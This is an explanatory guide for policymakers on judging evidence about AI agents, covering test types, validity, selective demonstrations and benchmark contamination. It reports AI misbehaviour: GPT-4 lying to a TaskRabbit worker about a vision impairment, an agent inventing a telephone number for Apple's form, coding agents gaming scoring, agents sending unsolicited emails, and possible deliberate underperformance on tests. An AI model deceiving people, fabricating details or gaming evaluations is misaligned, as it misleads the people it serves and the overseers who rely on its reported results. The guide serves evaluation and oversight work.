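# Judging evidence of what AI agents can do on their own: a guide for policymakers

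## AI agents, the ways they are tested, and the claims made about them

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model joined to software that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal. It can search the web, run programs, fill in forms, send messages and pay for things, with occasional human supervision or none. Agents are harder to judge than chatbots, which stop after each answer, because evaluators have to assess everything an agent does over hours or days, often on services that its makers do not control.

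### What an agent is made of

Suppose a household asks an agent to find and order the right pump for their dishwasher, for under $60 and delivered by Friday. The model is the central part of the agent. It is a program trained on large amounts of data that takes in text or images and produces text. The model cannot visit a shop by itself, so it works through the scaffold (some sources say "harness"), which is the software around it. The scaffold supplies the instructions, stores notes on what has happened so far, and connects the model to tools, here a web browser, an email account and a payment card. The model writes a request, such as a search for the dishwasher's part number, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the results. The model then writes its next request, and this loop continues until the agent has placed the order or given up. Each attempt at the task is called a run, and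 the transcript, or log, is the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did during the run.

Changing the scaffold produces a different agent, even if the model is the same, so a claim that names only the model is incomplete. The order confirmation is also a poor guide to what the agent did. The pump may arrive on Friday even though the agent also signed the household up for a monthly subscription, which would appear only in the transcript.

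Experts do not agree on exactly what separates an agent from a chatbot. Some definitions are based on tool use, others on planning, and others on continual learning. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a Brookings Institution workshop, recommends treating agency as a matter of degree and asking what functions a system can perform and how it can fail. That seems the right advice for regulators, because arguing over whether a product counts as an agent is rarely useful.

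An agent's capability, reliability and propensity are separate properties. Capability is what it can do when it is set up well and tries. Reliability is how often, and how consistently, it succeeds at the same kind of task. Propensity is what it tends to do when nobody has asked for that behaviour. The agent that orders the pump may be capable of the job, succeed four times in five, and tend to invent details when a form requires information it does not have.

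The last of these examples is real. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers combined Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but the researchers blame the agent for only one of these interventions, when it lost track of login details they had already given it.

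So the agent had the capability, or very nearly had it. The experiment provides little evidence about reliability, since there was only one full run. The transcript also revealed a behaviour that the approval did not. The agent made up a telephone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help elsewhere in the same run. This may reflect a propensity, but the researchers had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help against it, and they concede that this may have pushed it towards inventing the number.

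### Five levels of testing

Kapoor and colleagues sort the ways of testing AI systems into five levels, from cheap and simple to slow and laborious. An essay version, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, explains what each level is good for.

Sets of single questions are among the simplest tests. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a well-known example. A program can mark thousands of answers at little cost, and every model gets the same questions, so results are easy to compare. But the best models have little room left to improve on many of these sets. People also rarely use these systems to answer multiple-choice questions.

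Open-ended chat tests, such as WildBench, require free-form replies and capture more of what makes an answer good or bad. But the exchanges are short, so they reveal little about how a system would handle a job with forty steps.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Agent benchmarks scored by outcome give an agent a task in a sealed-off environment and check the end result, not how the agent reached it. In SWE-bench, the agent repairs faults in real software projects, and a repair counts as correct if it passes the tests written for that fault. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, argues that a bare pass or fail can mislead because shortcuts and quirks of the test can push the score up or down, the score may not predict usefulness in practice, and an agent may pass despite taking a dangerous action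 on the way. SWE-bench has the second of these problems, since the people who maintain the software projects would reject many of the repairs that pass.

Some agent benchmarks include transcript analysis. Evaluators, usually with the help of software, check the agent's logs for errors and for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks agents can complete, both work this way. Adding transcript analysis costs more, and the tasks are still specified in advance and run in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world.

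Open-world evaluations are the fifth level. An agent gets one or a few long, realistic tasks, often on live services. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators judge the result by reading the transcript closely. The App Store experiment is one example. Its strength is that the forms and the reviewers were real. But another team could not repeat it exactly, and it cannot rank two agents, because luck in a single run may affect the result more than the difference between them. Evaluators also cannot be sure they have found everything important in the transcripts, which for long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write).

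Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can overstate or understate what agents can do. A task precise enough for automatic marking is also precise enough for developers to train on, so scores may rise faster than ability. An agent may also fail because a website showed it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software, and this will be scored as inability. Some tasks are also too expensive to repeat several hundred times to get an average. For example, an Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run.

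The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. For example, OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for human experts to grade, but many published results come from GDPval-AA, which has a language model grade the same tasks. That is a different kind of evidence, so anyone who receives a score should ask whether people or a model graded the work.

The tests on the scale suit different questions, so their order is not a ranking from worse to better. An official who wants to know which of two agents makes fewer booking errors needs a benchmark with many runs, and an open-world evaluation would be close to useless. But one well-documented attempt may be more informative if the question is whether agents can open shop accounts without human help at all.

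### From a score to a claim

A test at any level produces a result on particular tasks, but the claim that reaches a policymaker is nearly always broader. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. The "construct" is that ability, such as reasoning or competence at running a business, which nobody can observe directly.

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), sets out three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the test actually measure, and do the two match? It distinguishes criteria, which can be measured directly, from constructs, which cannot. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion, and a good score on sums supports the claim that a model will serve as a calculator, but gives almost no support to the claim that it is intelligent. The brief applies the same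 reasoning to GPQA, a respected test on which a high score is good evidence that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in science. Companies have cited such scores as proof of "graduate-level reasoning", but that is a construct, and multiple-choice answers are weak evidence for it.

The underlying paper, *Measurement to Meaning* by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), makes the same complaint that grand claims rest on narrow tests. Validity therefore depends on the claim a test is used to support. The same score can be valid evidence for a modest claim and poor evidence for an ambitious one, so a policymaker can't judge whether GPQA is a good benchmark until somebody has said what it is supposed to show.

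The gap between test results and the claims made about them is wider for agents, because the names of agent tasks sound like jobs. For example, the C compiler built by an agent compiled the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and passed 99% of a demanding set of tests. But the code it produced was less efficient than the code produced by GCC, the standard free compiler, with GCC's optimisations switched off. Admirers saw months of expert work done in two weeks, while critics saw something no competent compiler engineer would ship. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, nobody had specified beforehand what the experiment was meant to measure, so both sides could cite the result in their favour. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can produce a working compiler, but not that an agent can replace a compiler engineer.

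Tabassi and colleagues add predictive validity, which is whether a test result forecasts performance in real use. This notion is often more useful to regulators because they can check it by letting the agent work under supervision for a month and comparing its performance with the test result.

### Five claims and the evidence they need

Most claims policymakers hear about AI agents are of five kinds: that an agent can do X, cannot do X, does X reliably, does X without being asked, or will soon do X. These claims sound alike, and speakers switch between them without notice, but they require different evidence. The table gives the minimum evidence that should persuade a careful reader of each claim. High-stakes decisions will need more.

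| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It can do X | One sound run, with the full transcript, a list of every human intervention, and a check that the result is real |
| It cannot do X | Repeated failure under serious efforts to bring the ability out, together with stated and reviewed assumptions about who might try, by what route, and with what resources |
| It does X reliably | Many runs of the same agent on tasks like those it will meet in use, with every result counted |
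| It does X unasked | For "it has happened": one transcript in which neither the instructions nor the scoring called for X. For "it tends to": a count over many ordinary runs |
| It soon will do X | Comparable measurements of successive models, an open forecasting method, and a reason to think that the trend carries over to X |

The slide from "can" to "reliably" is probably the commonest. Tabassi and colleagues compare the field to the age of the Wright brothers: impressive demonstrations under controlled conditions, well short of what sustained use requires. Kapoor and colleagues report in their essay that agents have improved much more slowly on measures of reliability than on average accuracy. The difference becomes large once an agent is in wide use. If an agent gets 95% of purchases right and customers make 100,000 purchases a day through it, it will get 5,000 wrong every day. A demonstration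 of one correct purchase is compatible with that figure, and with far worse ones. (How companies choose which runs to show is a matter for the next section.)

The claim that an agent does something unasked is a claim about propensity, or what the agent tends to do, and the instructions it was given are part of the evidence. If the scoring rewards an agent for not asking questions, the evaluator is partly responsible when the agent invents an answer, such as the telephone number.

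"It soon will" can mean that future models will do what no present model can, or that something a skilled team with money to spend can already do will become cheap and common. The second claim is much better supported, because the capability has been demonstrated and only its cost and spread are in doubt. The App Store experiment cost about $1,000, with $25 spent on writing and submitting the app and around $975 on checking whether Apple had replied. Kapoor and colleagues think that changes to the scaffold could cut the total tenfold, and they warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because a spammer would have to pay for the initial set-up only once. A regulator can act on that forecast without any theory of how fast AI is progressing.

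### Why "cannot" is harder to prove than "can"

A single success proves that an AI agent can do a task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound, meaning that the system can do at least this much, and say that success establishes the capability conclusively. That holds if the agent did the task itself, did not find the answer online, and had no help that the report leaves out. Even then, the proof covers only the task as set. An agent that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same source. That score doesn't show how well the agent would do against a company's actual network, where it might do better or worse.

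Failing a test proves much less than passing one, because the agent may lack the ability or the evaluators may not have found the way to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart, writing in 2024 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, give an example from software security. In one benchmark, the model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common class of programming flaw. When another team put the same model in a better scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A regulator who had concluded from the first result that the model could not exploit these flaws would have been badly wrong, and could not have learned this from that result alone.

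Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out an agent's full capability. Any claim that an agent cannot do something assumes that the elicitation was good enough, and it makes other assumptions too. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets them out. Suppose a developer reports that its agent cannot help anyone break into a power company, citing its failure on a set of simpler hacking exercises. The conclusion follows only if three things are true. The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways the agent could do harm. The exercises must be a necessary step towards the real attack, so that an agent that fails them could not succeed by another path. And the elicitation must have been adequate.

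A forecast that an agent will not soon be dangerous needs even more evidence. Developers commonly look for precursor abilities, simpler skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and treat their absence as a sign that there is time left. This works only if the dangerous ability depends on the simpler skills and appears long enough after them for another round of tests to take place in between. Barnett and Thiergart see no rigorous way to justify either assumption at present. The simpler skills and the dangerous ability might appear together if they have a common cause.

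Tests of propensity, meaning what an agent tends to do, are lopsided in the same way. Evaluators sometimes give an agent a chance to misbehave when no one appears to be watching. If it misbehaves, they learn that it will do so in at least some situations. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised the test.

Tests in which a model fails to do dangerous work can still provide some evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle support a judgement about misuse by people, provided that the evaluators are better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. A developer can give evaluators an advantage by providing a version of the model without safety training and letting them train it further for the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access to the ordinary version. If specialists with those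 advantages try hard and fail, it is reasonable to infer that an amateur will fail too. The inference is weaker for a hostile state with its own experts. It no longer holds if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because attackers then have what the evaluators had.

The evidence can support a narrower and more useful claim than "it cannot", such as that people with no more than a specified level of skill and access are unlikely to get this help from this version of the agent, as long as the weights stay secure. Others can challenge every part of that claim and test some parts. If a second team with a larger budget tries the same tasks and gets much better results, the first team did not adequately elicit the agent's abilities. An expert can look for a way to cause the real harm that does not require the skills tested. *Declare and Justify*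 proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind such claims, with their justifications, and have outside experts review them.

Barnett and Thiergart are much more pessimistic about agents that might do harm of their own accord. Such an agent could find routes that no human evaluator has thought of, or underperform on purpose, and they know of no method that would justify assuming that tests have revealed everything it can do. Their argument looks sound against any flat assurance that a highly capable agent could not cause a catastrophe. It has less force where something other than the agent's own limits restricts the damage. If the bank refuses any payment above $100, it is enough to show that the bank's limit holds, which is much easier to test than whether the agent is incapable of spending $10,000.

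### The decisions at stake

Policymakers usually need evidence of what an agent can do to make a decision. Three kinds of decision come up often: whether a developer may release a model, what safeguards must be in place, and whether an agent may spend money or enter into agreements on someone's behalf.

The decision to release a model depends mostly on what it can and cannot do. If a regulator wrongly accepts that a model cannot help with an attack, the harm may be severe, and published weights cannot be recalled. If the regulator wrongly believes that it can help, the public temporarily loses a useful product or gets a needlessly restricted one. The decision to let an agent make transactions depends more on its reliability and propensities. Granting permission too freely exposes customers to wrong orders and commitments they never wanted. But an official who is too cautious keeps people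 from a working service that would benefit them, perhaps because of failures that a newer version no longer makes.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the usual response is to add safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how several companies did this in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had no proof that the models would help, but they released them with additional protections.

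Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it does not say how to resolve this. One sensible response is to require stronger evidence for decisions that are harder to undo. Modest evidence can justify a three-month trial with low spending limits, because an official can end the trial and it will produce better evidence. Publishing a model's weights requires stronger evidence because it cannot be undone.

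The burden of proof also matters. If a rule permits release unless the regulator shows danger, the regulator only has to show that the agent can do something dangerous. One sound test run may be enough, but someone has to look for the danger. If the rule instead forbids release until the developer shows safety, the developer has to show that the agent cannot do such things, and that conclusion rests on assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart favour the second rule for the most dangerous systems. They propose that development stop if tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer fails to justify its assumptions. Because it is much harder to show that an agent cannot do something than that it can, the choice of rule may decide more cases than any individual test result.

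## What a demonstration proves and what it leaves out

A demonstration is one run, or a few, that someone chose to show what an agent can do. A genuine run proves that the agent can do the task at least once under that run's conditions. Most disputes are about those conditions: how many attempts failed first, what people had prepared, where they stepped in, what counted as success, how much it all cost, and how much credit the people deserve.

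### The attempts nobody sees

Suppose a company shows a film of its agent booking a complicated trip without a mistake. The agent succeeds at this task only 5% of the time, but the company ran it 50 times and filmed every attempt. Each attempt has a 95% chance of failing, so the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%, and the company has about a 92% chance of getting at least one success to show. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten and gets a single attempt has a 90% chance of producing the same film, so a viewer can't tell the two agents apart from the film alone.

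The film would be much better evidence if the company had announced a single attempt beforehand and let viewers watch it. The good agent would then be 18 times as likely to succeed as the bad one (90% against 5%). With 50 private attempts, the good agent is almost certain to succeed at least once and the bad one has a 92% chance of doing so, so the difference between them nearly disappears.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the booking site blocks the agent every time, 50 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Selection can also happen without any intent to deceive. If twenty teams each try a different ambitious task and only the successful teams publish their results, every report may be honest, but the reports together will make agents look more capable than they are.

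An agent with a low success rate can still do harm. If each attempt costs $20, a 5% success rate means an average cost of $400 per success. A spammer who can see at a glance which attempts worked might consider that cheap, but a household would have no use for an agent that books the wrong flights 19 times out of 20. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that people who publish a best run should also report, where they can, the success rate per dollar or the chance of at least one success in a stated number of tries. A regulator could use either figure to judge who could afford to repeat the demonstration.

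### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known demonstration of an AI agent appeared in March 2023 in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's tests and risks. It included a short account of the model hiring a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and lying to the worker to get a CAPTCHA solved. The evaluators, a group at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that later became METR, wanted to know whether a model could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles.

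ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* is the evaluators' own account of the run. They told the model in the prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. The prompt also included a TaskRabbit account, a false name (Mary Brown), an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it instructed and gave it the contents of each page as text. The group described this researcher as "fairly forgiving" when a command was ambiguous.

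The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed handing the problem to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced this proposal with a note that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, who solved one, and then a second appeared. The worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The worker sent the second answer. The model left a five-star review and a 10% tip, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time it returned to the login page. The researcher did not want to trouble the worker again and ended the run.

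So the model never got into the account, though most readers were left with the impression that it did. Joseph Cox's report for Vice relied on the system card's description, which ended with the line "The human then provides the results." The description is accurate but ends just before the failure. Boing Boing (2023) wrote that if you give a bot money to spend on TaskRabbit, "apparently anything is possible". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the worker as a person harmed on its *TaskRabbit worker* page.

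ARC had disclosed that a researcher was acting as the browser. But thinkingaides points out in *Modern-day Ghost Stories* that the disclosure was in a note that appeared when readers hovered over the text, while the main text described the model navigating to the website itself. Few people who retell a story will look for such notes.

The same blog's *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* argues that a fair researcher would have stopped and started a new run when the model forgot that it could not solve CAPTCHAs. That would be right if the aim had been to measure what GPT-4 could do alone. But ARC Evals was exploring abilities slightly beyond those of existing models, and at the time it let people help with obstacles that seemed trivial. Its method was stricter in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), where people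 altered the agent's behaviour only to get past refusals.

Even with these caveats, the lie shows that GPT-4 could invent a plausible excuse and use it to deceive a person. Nobody suggested the lie, and one instance is enough to show the ability. The run is weaker evidence of what GPT-4 tended to do, since the prompt had already given it a false name to use. It is no evidence that the model would think of hiring a human, because the prompt told it to hire one.

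### A C compiler for $20,000

The people behind a demonstration may also do much of their work before the run starts. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6, write a C compiler by working in parallel on the same code. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they took nearly 2,000 sessions to produce 100,000 lines of code, which can build the Linux kernel for three families of processor.

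Carlini describes the agents as working "without active human intervention". That seems a fair description of the run, but it leaves out the preparation. As the blogger sahilds1 (2026) notes, Carlini had to design and build the scaffolding, tests, environment and feedback that let the agents work without him. Good tests are a large part of a project like this, because an agent can use them to check at once whether its latest change worked. The $20,000 in model fees also excludes his time. It is roughly what the compiler would cost somebody who already had an engineer of Carlini's ability to set up the work.

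Accounts of the project differ on who deserves credit for the compiler. The headline of Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) credits the agents, although the article mentions "key caveats". *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, published by the programmers' association ACCU, says that "a team at Anthropic plus an LLM" wrote it. Both descriptions are defensible, but the second is the better guide for an official who wants to know whether a firm with no expert engineers could do the same.

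The same problem affects a project in which an engineer at Cloudflare, an internet company, used Claude to reimplement Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites. The project took about a week and cost about $1,100. But Kapoor and colleagues note that Next.js was well specified and already had tests, and that existing software provided much of the functionality.

People also disagreed about how good the compiler was. Chris Lattner, who has created several widely used compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes his verdict that it resembles "a competent textbook implementation", the sort of thing a strong team of undergraduates might produce. Users were less flattering. Kapoor and colleagues cite the first complaint in the project's public list of faults, titled "Hello world does not compile",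 which refers to the program beginners write on their first day. They also report that progress stalled at around 100,000 lines, when fixing one fault began to break things that had worked.

The agents' compiler could build Linux, but strangers could not rely on it, so whether the agents succeeded depends on how success is defined. In some demonstrations, success is defined even more loosely. At Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, hundreds of agents spent a week writing a web browser of more than a million lines, which could display simple websites but was far from ready for real use. An OpenAI employee had an agent work for 25 hours on a design tool. He reported that it wrote 35,000 lines, but according to Kapoor and colleagues, his report contains no substantive analysis of how well the tool works. Hours worked and lines written measure effort, and agents can put in almost any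 amount of it.

### Who found the enzyme?

The division of credit became a matter of public dispute in September 2026. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. One of the agents had noticed such an enzyme beside a series of repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART.

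The agents did much of the work. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising, work that Anthropic says would take an experienced scientist weeks or months. The company's own paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites transcripts in which Claude spotted the repeats by reading the DNA directly.

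But people chose the family of enzymes and asked for "interesting new examples" of it. Human scientists also carried out all the laboratory experiments, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports. The researchers did not publish their exact prompts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Without the prompts, outsiders cannot judge how much the agents had to work out themselves. An instruction to look for repeats beside the enzyme, for example, would have given away most of the answer, far more than an instruction to look for anything odd.

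Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years but had not yet published. They had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared their key findings with it in the process. Mestre told The Irish Times he was concerned that Anthropic might have used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published description of the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work.

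If Mestre's account is right, his team found the system first, but Claude may still have found it independently. Transcripts can't settle whether it did, because they record what the agents read and wrote during the search, not what the model had learned in training. Outsiders will have only Anthropic's word on that unless someone independent examines the training data.

How important the find is remains a separate question. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results were interesting but "don't demonstrate gene editing".

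Some experimental support arrived in November. Omics! Omics!'s *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026), a blog post by a scientist at the biotechnology company Ginkgo, reports that his colleagues tested the predicted enzymes and found that several work as reverse transcriptases. The tests cost $14,000 at list prices. Ginkgo sells this service, so it has an interest in publicising the result, but another laboratory could repeat the experiment. The result supports the biological prediction but does not settle who found the system first or whether it can edit genes. Unless Mestre's suspicion proves correct, it is reasonable to conclude that agents can search a huge database and pick out an anomaly that experts consider worth pursuing. That ability is useful, but it is much less than the phrase "autonomously discovered" suggests.

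### An app in the App Store

The App Store experiment introduced earlier (CRUX #1) is a good comparison because its researchers published most of the details that other demonstrations leave out. They gave the agent a virtual Mac with permission to do almost anything on it, and accounts with Apple's developer programme, Gmail and GitHub (a site for storing code). Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. They then did two dry runs to find faults in the scaffold, stopping before submission to avoid wasting Apple's reviewers' time.

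Kapoor and colleagues defined success as publication of the app. They also counted the times people had to step in, and separated the unavoidable interventions from those that reflected a limitation of the agent. They told the agent that it was being tested. An agent knowing this is a serious problem for tests of how it behaves, but it matters less here because an agent that gets an app published has shown that it can, even if it knows it is being tested.

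The agent built and submitted its app in about 45 minutes, and Apple took ten days to approve it. The researchers attributed four of the five interventions to causes outside the agent. Apple's software does not let a program click through certain security prompts, such as those for two-factor sign-in. The researchers also had to approve the release themselves, and the scaffold crashed once and needed a restart. The fifth intervention concerned the mislaid login details. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent then found a stored access key and used that instead.

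The researchers acknowledge that their classification of the crash was a judgement call. It would be hard to defend to a customer, because the scaffold is part of the agent, and when the scaffold crashes, the agent stops working. Counting the crash as a failure gives two failures instead of one, which hardly changes the result. But readers can make this correction only because the researchers described each intervention.

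A second app would cost far less than the roughly $1,000 spent on this one. All but $25 of that went on checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set the scaffold to check every five minutes instead of its usual thirty, which made the wait much more expensive. Partway through, without being asked, the agent passed the checks to subagents and began keeping shorter notes, and the running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

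Apple approved the app even though the invented telephone number, which only the transcripts revealed, was from a range reserved for fiction. Apple also missed or tolerated a sound switch that does nothing and obvious formatting errors in the App Store screenshot. Its approval is therefore a weak sign of quality. Because the reviewers raised no substantive objections, the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

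### Six questions to ask about a demonstration

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations to people who run experiments like this one. A policymaker can turn them into questions for anyone presenting a demonstration.

1. What ability was this meant to show, and what follows if it worked? The answer should date from before the run. Otherwise the demonstrator can choose whichever definition of success fits the result.

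2. When, why and how did people step in? In one experiment, researchers asked two coding agents to train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed when left alone and produced solutions that gamed the scoring, but one of them succeeded with human guidance. A film of that success would be misleading without the guidance.

3. Can outsiders read the full transcripts? Publishing them does not make the run repeatable, but it lets other people check the analysis and look for things that the demonstrators missed or preferred not to mention.

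4. Who or what was watching the agent as it worked? In AI Village, a long-running project in which agents pursue open-ended goals, agents attempted to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. The CRUX researchers checked progress daily and still did not notice the false telephone number until later. They recommend having a second agent watch for anomalies as they happen.

5. What practice runs came first, and what changed after them? Dry runs are good practice because they expose faults in the set-up. They are also an easy place to hide failed attempts, so the demonstrator should say how many there were and how far each one got.

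6. What did it cost, and would a larger budget have changed the result? The answer should include staff time and failed runs. Of the ten projects that Kapoor and colleagues survey, two disclosed no cost at all.

None of the six directly covers how many full attempts the demonstrators made. That would be the first thing to ask, because 50 attempts can easily make a poor agent look like a good one.

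### What a single run is good for

Many researchers would object that a single run, which nobody can repeat exactly, is not science. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and add further problems. Judging the result takes experts a lot of time. It is also hard to measure progress by repeating the task, because the internet changes and a later agent may have found a description of how an earlier one did it. Even when the attempt is announced in advance, one success is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still pass.

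Defenders of such demonstrations reply that large samples are necessary for estimating an average, but not for showing that something is possible. Before the App Store experiment, Apple could reasonably have doubted that an agent could get through its forms and its review with so little help. Another hundred runs would have given a better estimate of the success rate, while adding a hundred submissions for Apple's reviewers to handle, but Apple had reason to prepare for automated spam after the first run. New abilities usually take time to spread, so an early warning gives institutions time to prepare.

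The two sides are mostly talking about different decisions. The objection should prevail when an official is deciding whether to approve an agent for public use, which of two suppliers to choose, or whether a company may advertise its agent as dependable. These decisions depend on how often the agent fails, which a single success cannot show. The reply is convincing when the decision is whether to warn the businesses affected, review rules that assume every applicant is a person, pay for better defences or commission a systematic test. These steps are fairly cheap and make sense even if the agent succeeds only occasionally. But a ban on apps submitted by agents would burden honest developers, so a regulator should first find out how many such apps are arriving and how many are spam.

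## Checking the tasks, the grading and the human comparison in a systematic test

Officials who need to know how often an agent fails, or which of two agents is better, will usually receive a systematic evaluation. In this kind of test, the evaluator fixes the tasks, scoring rules and number of runs in advance and reports all results. Most systematic evaluations are benchmarks. Fixed rules and full reporting keep evaluators from hiding attempts, but the tasks may still be poorly chosen or the marking wrong. In 2026, auditors found serious faults in three of the most widely cited benchmarks.

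The law gives little guidance on which benchmarks to trust, so regulators have to inspect the benchmarks themselves. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the EU's AI Act requires some developers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods but hardly explains what those are.

### What the tasks stand for

An inspection should start with where the tasks came from. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of coding agents, has 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company made it in 2024. Engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, three to a problem, and kept those that seemed fair. In each problem, the agent gets a written report of a fault that a human programmer has since fixed,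 and has to fix it too. Tests that the agent cannot see then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

El Filali and Bedar suggest asking whether a system that could do the tasks would make anyone more productive. Sorting sentences into 19 categories of sentiment, a common academic exercise, does badly by this standard. Repairing software does well, since programmers do it every day. (The standard comes from Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, so it is no surprise that SWE-bench meets it.)

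But the repairs are small. In the 95 problems covered by METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the human fix changed about 17 lines of code on average. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to software.) In an earlier METR study of harder changes, the average was over 500 lines. A high score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore good evidence about small repairs but much weaker evidence about large projects.

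The need for easy marking also narrows the choice of tasks. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. A program must be able to check every answer, which is often a whole number. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that such problems require rather different skills from other mathematics. If so, FrontierMath tests only part of what mathematicians do.

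### Whether the models had seen the answers

Contamination means that test problems or their answers were in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its problems come from public code that many developers train on. To look for contamination, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the worst cases for leaks.

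OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added this option. Success on a question that nobody could answer from the information given is a strong sign of contamination. But OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds to a score, so readers cannot subtract it.

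Answers can also leak during the test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the newer SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. When Epoch runs SWE-bench Verified, it guards against this by cutting off the network and deleting every record later than the fault report, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. These steps don't affect what a model learned in training.

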